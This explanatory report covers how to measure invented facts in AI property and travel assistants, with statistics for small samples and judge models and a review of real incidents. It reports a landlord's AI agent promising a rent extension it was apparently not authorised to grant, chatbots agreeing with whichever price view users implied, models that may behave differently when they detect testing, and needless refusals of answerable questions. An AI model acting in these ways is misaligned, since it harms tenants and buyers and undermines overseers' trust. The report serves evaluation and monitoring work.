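Beike's model leads in the first column and GPT-4o in the second. When nearly every question contains a real name, even a slight tendency to deny real places produces a significant number of errors. The two models tie when about 2.8% of questions contain a fictional name. But Beike's model denied only about three real places in the whole test, which is too few for a portal to base its choice between the two on.

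*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across a broader population of similar questions, according to ExecutiveGov. A portal needs the second kind of figure, for the questions its own customers ask.

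Customers also word their questions differently from testers. The four models tested in ReCoQA scored between 67% and 83% on its main test but almost the same as each other on the 100 real questions, which kept buyers' grammatical mistakes and colloquialisms. A sample of 100 can't rule out smaller differences, but a portal that paid more for the top-scoring model might have gained nothing. Zhang and colleagues also discarded about 35% of the questions they first generated, including implausible ones that real customers will still ask, such as how long it takes to walk to a place 20 kilometres away.

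### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose a portal's staff read 300 answers, each from a different conversation, and find no invented facts. If 1% of all answers contained one, the chance of finding none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, the sample therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%. On a service with 10,000 conversations a day and one answer in each, that rate would mean about 100 answers with invented facts every day.

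When every answer in a test is clean, dividing three by the number of answers gives a rough upper limit on the rate of answers with invented facts. Three hundred clean answers suggest a rate below about 1%, and 3,000 suggest a rate below 0.1%.

The textbook margin of error fails badly here. For an observed rate p in n answers, it is:

> ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

When p is zero, the margin is also zero, which wrongly implies that 300 answers can prove the assistant never invents anything. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns against using this formula for samples smaller than a few hundred and recommends two alternatives, including the Wilson interval. For no inventions in 300 answers, the Wilson interval runs from zero to 1.3%. Its upper limit is slightly higher than the shortcut's because it also allows for error in the other direction. For three inventions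 in 300, the textbook formula gives a range of −0.1% to 2.1%, which includes impossible negative rates, while Wilson gives 0.3% to 2.9%.

These calculations assume that the answers are independent. If the staff had instead taken three answers from each of 100 conversations, they would have learned less, because an assistant that invents a school in its first answer may well mention it again in the next two. With three answers per conversation, the effective sample size is:

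> number of answers / (1 + 2r)

Here r measures how alike the answers in a conversation are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

| Similarity within conversations (r) | Effective sample from 300 answers | Highest rate compatible with no inventions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | about 1% |
| 0.5 | 150 | about 2% |
| 1 | 100 | about 3% |

The HabitatAgent trial by Yang and colleagues had this structure. If the answers are independent, its score of 95% has a Wilson interval of 91.9% to 96.9%. If each consultation counts as a single observation, the interval is wider, from 88.8% to 97.8%. The right interval probably lies between the two.

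In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the links between questions on the same passage roughly tripled the standard error, the usual measure of sampling uncertainty. The same problem arises if a tester asks about one fictional district ten times and counts the answers as ten independent results. Repeating the question shows how consistently the assistant treats that name, but it's a poor substitute for testing more names.

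### When the judge makes more mistakes than the assistant

Few deployers can pay people to read thousands of answers, so many will use a judge model. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers contain an invented fact, and the judge flags 95% of those answers but also 2% of the sound ones. It would flag 293 answers, of which 198 would be sound.

| | Answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Contain an invention | 100 | 95 |
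| Sound | 9,900 | 198 |
| Total | 10,000 | 293 |

The judge's measured rate is 2.93%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of its flags are false. Even GPT-4's 2.2% disagreement with REAL's annotators is higher than the rate to be measured in a good live service.

If the deployer knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the result:

> true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

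In the example, this is (2.93 − 2)/(95 − 2), or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which dates from 1978, to judge models. The deployer has to estimate both error rates by having people grade some of the answers the judge graded.

When inventions are rare, the judge's error rates have to be estimated very precisely. Suppose human graders find 300 answers sound, but the judge flagged six of them. The estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, with a Wilson interval from 0.9% to 4.3%. The corrected invention rate would be 2.05% if the true false-alarm rate were 1%, but would fall below zero if it were 3%.

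Lee and colleagues also give a formula for the uncertainty that remains after correction. In this example, it implies that people would have to grade about 3,400 sound answers to estimate the invention rate to within half a percentage point, even if the judge graded an unlimited number. If they instead checked 3,400 random answers for inventions, the margin would be about a third of a percentage point. So using this judge makes the estimate less precise when the true rate is 1%, and would start to help at around 2.5%.

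The judge is more useful for choosing which answers people should read. In the example, people would read all 293 flagged answers and find the 95 real inventions. They would then read, say, 1,000 of the 9,707 answers that the judge passed. If they found no inventions there, probably no more than about 0.3% of the passed answers, or 29, would contain one. The total would be between 95 and 124 inventions, a rate of 0.95% to 1.24%. If they instead read 1,293 answers chosen at random, they would find about 13 inventions, and the range would be wider, from 0.6% to 1.7%.

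ReCoQA includes examples of mistakes that its judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made on property questions. One question asked which housing estates in Hangzhou met certain limits on price, distance to a school and commuting time. The assistant named the right three estates in a different order from the answer key, and the judge marked it wrong. Another question asked how many shopping centres lay within two kilometres of an estate in Shenzhen. The right answer was 18. The assistant listed shopping centres without giving a number, and the judge marked it correct. A judge that accepts a list without counting it might also miss an invented name in it.

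Yet the judge's overall scores were within 0.31 percentage points of those from exact matching, or about nine answers on a test of roughly 2,900 questions. The judge may have made very few mistakes, or many that cancelled out, since one of the published mistakes lowers the score and the other raises it. Similar totals don't show that a judge is right about individual answers, which matters if a website plans to delete or correct whatever the judge flags. Zhang and colleagues concluded that exact matching was more reliable for their questions. Exact matching works for a count or a fixed list of estates, but not for descriptions of a neighbourhood, because no answer key could contain every acceptable one.

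### Conditions that change after the test

A reference register can produce the same kind of false alarms as a judge. Suppose an assistant mentions 10,000 places, of which 100 are invented, and the register lacks 3% of the real ones. A lookup then fails to find the 100 inventions and 297 real places, giving an apparent rate of 3.97%. If nobody adds new buildings to the register, its gap might grow to 4% in a year, and the apparent rate would rise to 4.96% although the assistant hadn't changed. Closed schools that remain on the register can lower the apparent rate, because a lookup still finds them.

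Results from one city, such as REAL's from Beijing, may not apply to another. Suppose a portal's assistant invents something in 0.5% of answers about the capital, where 80% of its customers are searching, and in 5% of answers about small towns, where the rest are. Its overall rate is 1.4%, but a test limited to the capital would give 0.5%. With a fixed number of answers, testing more places leaves fewer for each. If the portal divides 300 answers evenly among ten cities, finding no inventions in one city's 30 answers is still compatible with a rate of almost 10% there.

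Conversation length also matters, because REAL and ReCoQA test one answer at a time, while a renter may ask eight questions in a conversation. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, the chance that at least one of the eight does is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. The rate per conversation can therefore be several times the rate per answer on the same service. Clustering of inventions would lower the share of conversations affected and raise the average number of inventions in each affected conversation.

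In long conversations, it is also harder to tell whether the assistant introduced a fictional name or accepted one from the user. An assistant might tell a renter about a made-up property called Harrow Gardens, and the renter might then ask whether Harrow Gardens has a playground. A tester who looked only at that question would conclude that the renter had supplied the name and the assistant had accepted it. The tester has to trace each name to its first appearance in the conversation.

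When the deployer changes the model, the judge needs checking again, because its error rates may depend on which model's answers it is grading. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by their catch rate minus their false-alarm rate, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5's answers and only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3's. Fiedler also found a case in which applying the same correction for judge errors to two models made the better one appear worse, with high statistical confidence.

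A much smaller change can do this when inventions are rare. Suppose an update halves the true rate from 1% to 0.5%, but the new model's writing style raises the judge's false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%. The judge's measured rate is now 3.46%. A deployer who corrects this figure with the old error rates gets (3.46 − 2)/93, or 1.57%, and wrongly concludes that the update made the assistant worse.

The software around the model also differs in a live service. Zhang and colleagues stored the map service's replies so that every model would receive the same ones. That is sensible in a benchmark, but a live assistant has to handle closed roads, new bus routes and a map service that sometimes doesn't respond.

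### Refusing everything

An assistant that refused every question would have an invention rate of zero, so that figure means little without the rate of needless refusals.

Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) report these outcomes separately in *The Era by Eon Benchmark*. They generated a fictional company's sales, support and call records, computed the correct answers, and asked each of nine models the same 33 questions three times. The table gives the results for four of the models.

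| Model | Right | Wrong | Refused an answerable question | Gave no usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69 | 17 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 66 | 0 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 42 | 41 | 14 | 2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5.5, but it gave 17 wrong answers. GPT-5.5 gave no wrong answers but failed to answer a third of the time. For questions about pets or deposits, a landlord might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5. An accuracy score or an error rate alone wouldn't be enough to make that choice.

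The test also used a small sample, and repeating a question doesn't create a new one. If a model's three attempts at each question always agree, giving no wrong answers to 33 questions is compatible with an error rate of almost 9%. Only three of the 36 possible comparisons between two models showed a reliable difference in accuracy, and in all three GPT-5.4 Mini did worse than the other model.

### How a deployer could measure its own service

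Unlike outside testers, a deployer has its customers' real questions and the records its assistant read before answering. It still has to work out much of the monitoring method itself. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on 87 papers and three workshops, found wide agreement that live systems need monitoring but few validated ways to do it. Its open questions include how often to check and how much of the checking to leave to software.

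A reasonable plan would combine a sample of real conversations with planted questions. For the sample, the deployer would remove personal details and draw one answer from each of a random set of conversations. It could include extra conversations about small towns, then weight the results to match the real mix of customers. Software would look up every place name, and people would investigate the names it couldn't find. They would also read some of the answers that passed, to find errors a name lookup misses.

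Customers mention too few fictional names in real conversations for staff to measure how the assistant handles them. If one question in 200 contains such a name, a sample of 1,000 includes about five. Staff would therefore ask planted questions through test accounts on the live service, where the assistant has its usual instructions, records and software. They would match each question containing a fictional name with one containing a real name. The wording should come from customers' own questions, partly because, as Rao and colleagues note, some models can detect they are being tested and may behave differently.

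The two parts together give the rate customers meet. If the assistant accepts 5% of planted names, and 0.5% of real questions contain a fictional name, then about 0.025% of all questions lead it to accept one, or 2.5 in every 10,000. The deployer would keep the different errors apart:

| Rate | What counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting fictional names | Answers that treat a planted name as real | Planted questions with fictional names |
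| Introducing invented names | Answers in which the assistant is the first to mention a place that reviewers confirm doesn't exist | Sampled answers |
| Attribute errors | Wrong prices, sizes, policies and similar details | Details that reviewers could check |
| Needless refusals | Refusals when the records held the answer, and denials of real places | Questions that the records could answer |

Relation errors need a line of their own if the assistant discusses distances or school catchments, and so do names that reviewers can't resolve.

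After every change of model, instructions or data, the deployer would ask the planted questions again. Miller recommends comparing the two versions question by question, which can make the comparison considerably more precise. Suppose the old version accepts 20 of 400 fictional names and the new one accepts 32. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference of three percentage points has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so it could be chance. But suppose both versions accepted 18 of the same names, while two were accepted only by the old version and 14 only by the new one. Comparing the answers question by question then reduces the margin to 1.9 points, and the new version is almost certainly worse. The deployer should also add new names regularly, in case its engineers have tuned the assistant to the old ones.

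Finally, some errors do more harm than others. The table below compares two hypothetical versions of an assistant over 10,000 conversations, with a penalty for each error.

| Error | Penalty | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Attribute error | 40 | 50 | 80 |
| Needless refusal | 1 | 300 | 900 |
| Total penalty | | 3,300 | 4,500 |

Version B invents fewer than half as many names as Version A but has the worse total, because it gets more prices and policies wrong. If the penalty for an invented name were also 40, the totals would be 6,300 for A and 5,700 for B, and the deployer would choose B. The penalties are a judgement about harm, and a company could pick ones that make its product look better, so it should publish the separate counts as well as the total. It should still investigate any error that could make a customer lose a deposit or a home.

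Some property companies already publish figures from live services. QuintoAndar reports clicks and scheduled visits, and EliseAI reports the share of conversations that need no human. None of these figures would show that an assistant had invented a park, since a renter who believes the park exists has no reason to ask for a human and may be more likely to book a visit.

A portal could publish a useful rate in a few lines. It might state that it sampled 3,000 answers in October, one per conversation, across all the cities it serves, and that reviewers confirmed 24 of them introduced an invented name, a rate of 0.8% with a range of 0.5% to 1.2%. It would also give the model version, the date of its register, the number of names left unresolved and the rate of needless refusals. A rival could then publish a comparable figure, and a customer could tell whether "rarely makes mistakes" meant one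 answer in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

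## What buyers, tenants and firms have lost

In the known cases, nobody has shown that a buyer or tenant lost money because an AI invented a place. Travellers have wasted time and money looking for places that an AI made up. One tenant lost her home after a landlord's AI apparently agreed to wait for her rent, but that case involved a promise rather than an invented place.

| Case | What the AI got wrong | Class of error | Who acted on it | Loss shown |
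|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental advertisement in Farley, Australia | Named two schools that don't exist | Invented entity | Nobody, as far as anyone knows | None |
| Overdue rent in Raleigh, United States | Agreed to a date the landlord didn't honour | Unauthorised promise | A tenant | She lost her home, but the cause is in dispute |
| Penthouse sale in New York | Gave contradictory opinions on the price | Disputed judgement | Buyer and seller | None, because the sale went through |
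| House in the Cotswolds, England | Used an asking price as a sale price | Attribute error | Unknown | None |
| Hot springs in Weldborough, Tasmania | Described springs that don't exist | Invented entity | An uncertain number of tourists | Wasted journeys |
| "Sacred Canyon" in Peru | Described a canyon that doesn't exist | Invented entity | Two tourists | Nearly $160 |
| Festival in Jurilovca, Romania | Confirmed a festival that wasn't on that year | Attribute error | Reportedly thousands | Wasted time and money, with no total |

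### The Farley schools

In November 2024 the estate agency LJ Hooker advertised a house to rent in Farley, New South Wales. ChatGPT had written the description, which praised two schools that do not exist. The agency corrected the advertisement and apologised after Guardian Australia contacted it.

This is the clearest example in property of an AI inventing names, and the agency could have prevented it by looking up both schools in a directory.

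There is no report of anyone viewing or renting the house because of the schools. The OECD incident monitor's AI-written entry nevertheless calls the case "a realized harm", though its summary says only that the advertisement "could mislead potential renters". The label is defensible if publishing a misleading advertisement counts as a harm, since consumer law bans such advertisements even if nobody is misled. But including the Farley case in a total of financial losses would add a loss that nobody has shown.

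### The Raleigh rent extension

Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, North Carolina, owed $3,934.17 in rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email asking when she wanted to pay. She chose the end of the month and received the reply, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." An eviction notice arrived on 16 November. She was out of her home by 19 November, 11 days before the agreed payment date.

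The local broadcaster WRAL, which saw the emails, first reported the story, and *Landlord’s AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) summarises its reporting. When Mack confronted the leasing office, an employee allegedly told her that the emails came from Olivia, the landlord's AI agent, which had granted the extension by mistake. The complex had told residents in December 2025 that Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages normally carry an AI label, but these had none and ended "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments".

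The flat, the debt and the landlord were all real, so checking every name in the emails would not have revealed the error, which was a commitment the landlord apparently hadn't authorised. Access to records also made the message more convincing. One email expressed sympathy about a hole in Mack's bathroom ceiling, and she told WRAL she had taken the writer for someone in the office because "all my information was in there". An assistant with access to such details may still lack information about whether a court has ordered the tenant's eviction.

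The landlord disputes that the emails made any difference. Its spokesperson, Alfred Leach, argued on 24 November that Mack had already received notice of the eviction and that no payment plan would have altered a court-ordered lockout (Miraflor, 2026, *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?*). If the court order came before 8 November, Mack might have lost the flat whatever Olivia wrote.

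The emails could still have harmed her. Between 8 and 19 November she might have borrowed the money, negotiated with a person or found somewhere else to live. She had little reason to do any of that once she thought she had until the 30th. Her request afterwards was fairly modest: "If you told me till the 30th, I'll get out by the 30th." If a hotel room costs $100 a night, the 11 nights until the 30th come to $1,100, more than a quarter of the rent she owed. The loss caused by the emails could range from a few hotel bills to the home itself, depending on whether payment in full would have stopped the lockout.

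According to the newsletter article *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026), the company had not said publicly whether Olivia had authority to approve extensions, or whether employees read the exchange before going ahead with the eviction. Mack went to the Wake County courthouse on 19 November but was still evicted. She was still fighting the eviction on 2 December (Hill, 2026, *Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot*), and no ruling had been reported. *Moffatt*, in which an airline had to pay for its chatbot's mistake, is a Canadian decision and doesn't bind North Carolina courts.

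Jim Burgin, a state senator, has tried for three years to pass a "Bot Bill" requiring companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. He told WRAL that notification and liability are separate issues, and Mack's case supports that. A label would have warned her that software had written the emails, but she still would not have known whether the landlord would honor them.

### Prices and advice

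Ryan Serhant, who runs a New York brokerage, told a conference in June 2026 that ChatGPT had almost cost his firm a $50 million penthouse sale. According to *A ChatGPT prompt almost killed Ryan Serhant’s $50 million NYC penthouse deal* (Lake, 2026), the buyer asked the chatbot whether $50 million was too much, got a yes, and pulled out. The seller then asked whether $50 million was too little and also got a yes. Serhant won them back with information about private sales and a video about what had happened, and the sale went through.

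At least one of those answers was wrong, but neither contained an invented fact. They look more like the behaviour that REAL measured with fictional names, in which a model's answer follows whatever the question implies. Here the implication was about value, which can't be looked up in a register. Lake notes that penthouses like this one are notoriously hard to price because nobody can find comparable homes.

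The story also relies on Serhant's own account, and it helps him argue that wealthy clients still need agents. He said the video drew three million views in about three hours. ChatGPT may not have changed the buyer's mind. The two sides had fought hard over the price, and a buyer who wants to reopen a negotiation might use a chatbot's opinion as an excuse.

*AI property research risks costly errors, buying agents warn* (Loc, 2026) includes a more detailed example from Rob Fanshawe, a partner at the British buying agency Property Vision. A buyer asked an AI platform whether a £6 million house in the Cotswolds was worth its asking price. The platform found three nearby properties that suggested a lower price per square foot. For one, the platform had used an asking price; another needed a full refurbishment, and the third stood on a busy road. The best comparison, a similar house two streets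 away, had sold privately and never appeared on a portal.

These mistakes don't all skew the valuation in the same direction. The mistakes about the refurbishment and the busy road would make the £6 million house look overpriced when it wasn't. But houses often sell for less than the asking price, so correcting the first figure would probably have strengthened the case that £6 million was too much. Fanshawe warns of mistakes costing thousands of pounds, but he doesn't say what the buyer did next, so his example doesn't show a loss.

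In *AI tools provide inconsistent rental property advice*, Loc (2026) reports that the estate agency 1st Avenue asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google AI Mode what to look for when renting a flat. Only Claude mentioned gas and electrical safety documents, and only ChatGPT mentioned pests. Claude suggested spending no more than about a third of take-home pay on rent, while Google suggested less than 30% of gross income. For someone in England earning £36,000 a year, with no pension or student loan deductions, Claude's limit is roughly £820 a month and Google's is £900.

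The most important difference between the answers was about the law. Claude explained that open-ended tenancies had replaced fixed terms in England on 1 May 2026. Google advised checking whether the lease was fixed-term or rolling, which would be out of date for a private tenant in England, although the question didn't specify a country. The test provides little evidence about invented facts because the question wasn't about any particular place. Each chatbot was also asked only one question, so we can't tell whether the differences are lasting or just normal variation between answers.

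Serhant, Fanshawe and 1st Avenue all sell the human advice that their stories recommend. That doesn't make the errors less real, but all three have little reason to publicise cases where a chatbot saved a buyer from overpaying.

### Places that people went looking for

The best evidence that people act on invented places comes from Weldborough, a small town in north-east Tasmania. A tour company's website published an AI-generated article listing the "7 Best Hot Springs Tasmania Experiences for 2026", which included Weldborough Hot Springs. The article described the springs as "a peaceful escape" in the forest, CNN reported (Ralphs, 2026). Weldborough has never had hot springs (Euronews, 2026).

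Kristy Probert, the publican at the Weldborough Hotel, had "a lot of people ringing and turning up" over a couple of months, according to We Are Explorers. The New Daily's *Tourists flock to Tasmanian hot springs, only to find an AI hallucination* (2026) gave the number of tourists as "hundreds", qualified by "reportedly". Probert's account is safer because she met the visitors and didn't estimate a total. Weldborough is about 110 kilometres from Launceston, so a visitor from there would have driven about 220 kilometres there and back for nothing. The company behind the tour website admitted that its AI had "completely messed up", according to Great Walks' *Tour website's AI sends visitors to Tassie hotspots that don’t exist* (2026).

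In both the Weldborough and Farley cases, a firm published an AI's invention under its own name and admitted that the text came from an AI. Unlike in the Farley case, people in Tasmania set out to find the place.

The only case of an invented place with a reported cost comes from Peru. Miguel Ángel Góngora Meza, a trekking guide, met two tourists who planned to walk to the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay". The name combined two places that had nothing to do with the description. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1636* records that one tourist had paid nearly $160 to reach a rural road near Mollepata, where there was no guide or canyon. ZME Science's *Why trusting AI to plan your vacation could be a total disaster*, which retells a BBC report, gives that amount as the pair's combined spending. Góngora Meza was more worried about their safety than their money, because getting lost in the Andes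 can be dangerous.

Wrong details about real places can strand people too. ZME Science also describes a traveller stuck on Mount Misen in Japan after a chatbot gave the wrong time for the ropeway. In Romania, ChatGPT and other AI systems reportedly confirmed that a festival in Jurilovca would take place in 2026, though nobody had organised one. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania* (2026) attributes thousands of tourists' journeys to those answers. That summary is AI-generated, and the number deserves some caution. The festival is a real event, so some visitors may have come out of habit or because friends mentioned it.

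These cases make it more believable that a renter would cross a city to see a district that doesn't exist. They are weaker evidence that a renter would sign a lease because of an invented fact, since renters normally view the flat and deal with a landlord first, while a tourist can arrive at an invented place without speaking to anyone.

### Whether people check

In a 2024 survey cited by PlanetWare's *Why Rick Steves Cautions Travelers About Using AI To Plan A Trip*, about 33% of travellers who had used AI to plan a trip said it had given them incorrect information, and 37% said it hadn't given them enough useful information. The two groups may overlap.

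The 33% figure combines how often people received a wrong answer with how often they noticed:

> share reporting an error = share who received one × share of those who noticed

The share of travellers who received a wrong answer would be a third if all of them noticed it, or two thirds if only half did. The survey didn't measure how many errors went unnoticed, and some travellers may have blamed the AI for their own mistakes. Travellers are also more likely than renters to notice a wrong answer, because they soon visit the places in it. A renter without children may not discover for years that a nearby school the AI described doesn't exist.

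Some people check before they act. The phone calls were part of Probert's trouble, but anyone who phoned before setting out lost only a few minutes. JoAnne Kim read reviews and spoke to property managers before renting in Ardmore. Careful users rarely appear in incident reports because nothing happened to them, so the recorded cases can't show how common such users are.

The blogger fialka, in *AI didn't ruin your trip, you did*, blames travellers for handing over their judgement to a machine. That is a reasonable criticism of someone who walks into the Andes relying on a screenshot. It is less fair to the people who drove to Weldborough, because a tour company's website is an ordinary place to look for attractions and they may not have known that an AI had written the article. It hardly applies to Mack, who got her answer in an email from her landlord's office and would have had to ask the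 landlord to confirm it.

People can also make the mistake of checking a claim by asking an assistant. The penthouse seller took the buyer's objection back to ChatGPT and got the answer he wanted. A renter who asks an assistant whether it is sure about a school may do no better, since models performed badly when Yuan and colleagues asked them to check the names of agent skills.

### What it has cost firms

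The visible consequences for firms are corrections, apologies and bad publicity. LJ Hooker rewrote an advertisement. The Tasmanian company deleted its article, which was meant to bring in bookings, but news outlets in several countries still covered the mistake. Colony had to defend itself in the press and now faces a court challenge. The dispute is over $3,934.17, which Colony might have received on 30 November if it had waited.

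Serhant's brokerage came closest to a large loss. At a 2% commission, a failed $50 million sale would have cost it $1 million. The error came from a chatbot the firm hadn't deployed and couldn't correct. The same was true for Probert, who spent months answering questions about another company's article.

Regulators could discipline an agent over an advertisement like the one in Farley, and customers could complain or sue. A firm's insurance might cover such a claim, depending on whether the policy treats an assistant's answers as part of the firm's professional work. Coverage may not matter for small claims, since the 812.02 Canadian dollars that Air Canada had to pay would probably fall below many businesses' deductibles. To set a sensible premium, an insurer also needs to know how often claims arise and how much they cost, which is hard to estimate from a handful of cases with almost no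 recorded sums.

Prevention also takes staff time, and landlords use software like Olivia partly to save that time. But a landlord could require a person to approve only replies that agree to a payment date, waive a fee or change a lease, and leave routine questions about the gym to the software. Burgin suggested a step that would take even less work: "Before someone evicted that lady, they should have reviewed their documents."

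Firms have less reason to prevent errors that nobody traces to them. If a renter wastes an afternoon looking for a park that an AI assistant invented, for example, only the renter is harmed.

### What incident counts miss and exaggerate

An error has to pass through several stages before it becomes a recorded incident. Suppose AI assistants mislead 10,000 renters by inventing schools. The shares below are made up, but each is plausible.

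| Stage | Share who get this far | Renters left |
|---|---|---|
| Finds out that the school doesn't exist | 40% | 4,000 |
| Remembers that an assistant was the source | 25% | 1,000 |
| Complains to someone outside the company | 2% | 20 |
| Reaches a newspaper or an incident database | 5% | 1 |

One recorded case would then stand for 10,000 misled renters. If each share were twice as large, the same harm would produce 16 recorded cases. The number of recorded cases is therefore a very poor measure of harm, and it could rise from one year to the next simply because journalists had become more interested.

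The second stage is a particular problem for property. Someone moving house may use two portals and a general chatbot, talk to an agent, and ask friends. By the time she discovers that the school does not exist, she may not remember where she heard about it.

Counting news articles instead of events can also make a few cases look like many. As fialka noted, the story of the Peruvian canyon spread from the BBC to news outlets around the world, but those outlets were repeating one guide's account of one meeting. The AI Incident Database qualifies its entry with "reportedly" and "purportedly". The many articles about Raleigh likewise go back to WRAL.

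News coverage also favours certain errors. An invented sacred canyon makes a better headline than a flat that is 14 square metres smaller than the assistant claimed, even if the tenant loses more money. Invented places therefore probably make up a larger share of published incidents than of the errors customers encounter. Wrong prices, floor areas and pet policies may do more damage in total, though they are rarely reported.
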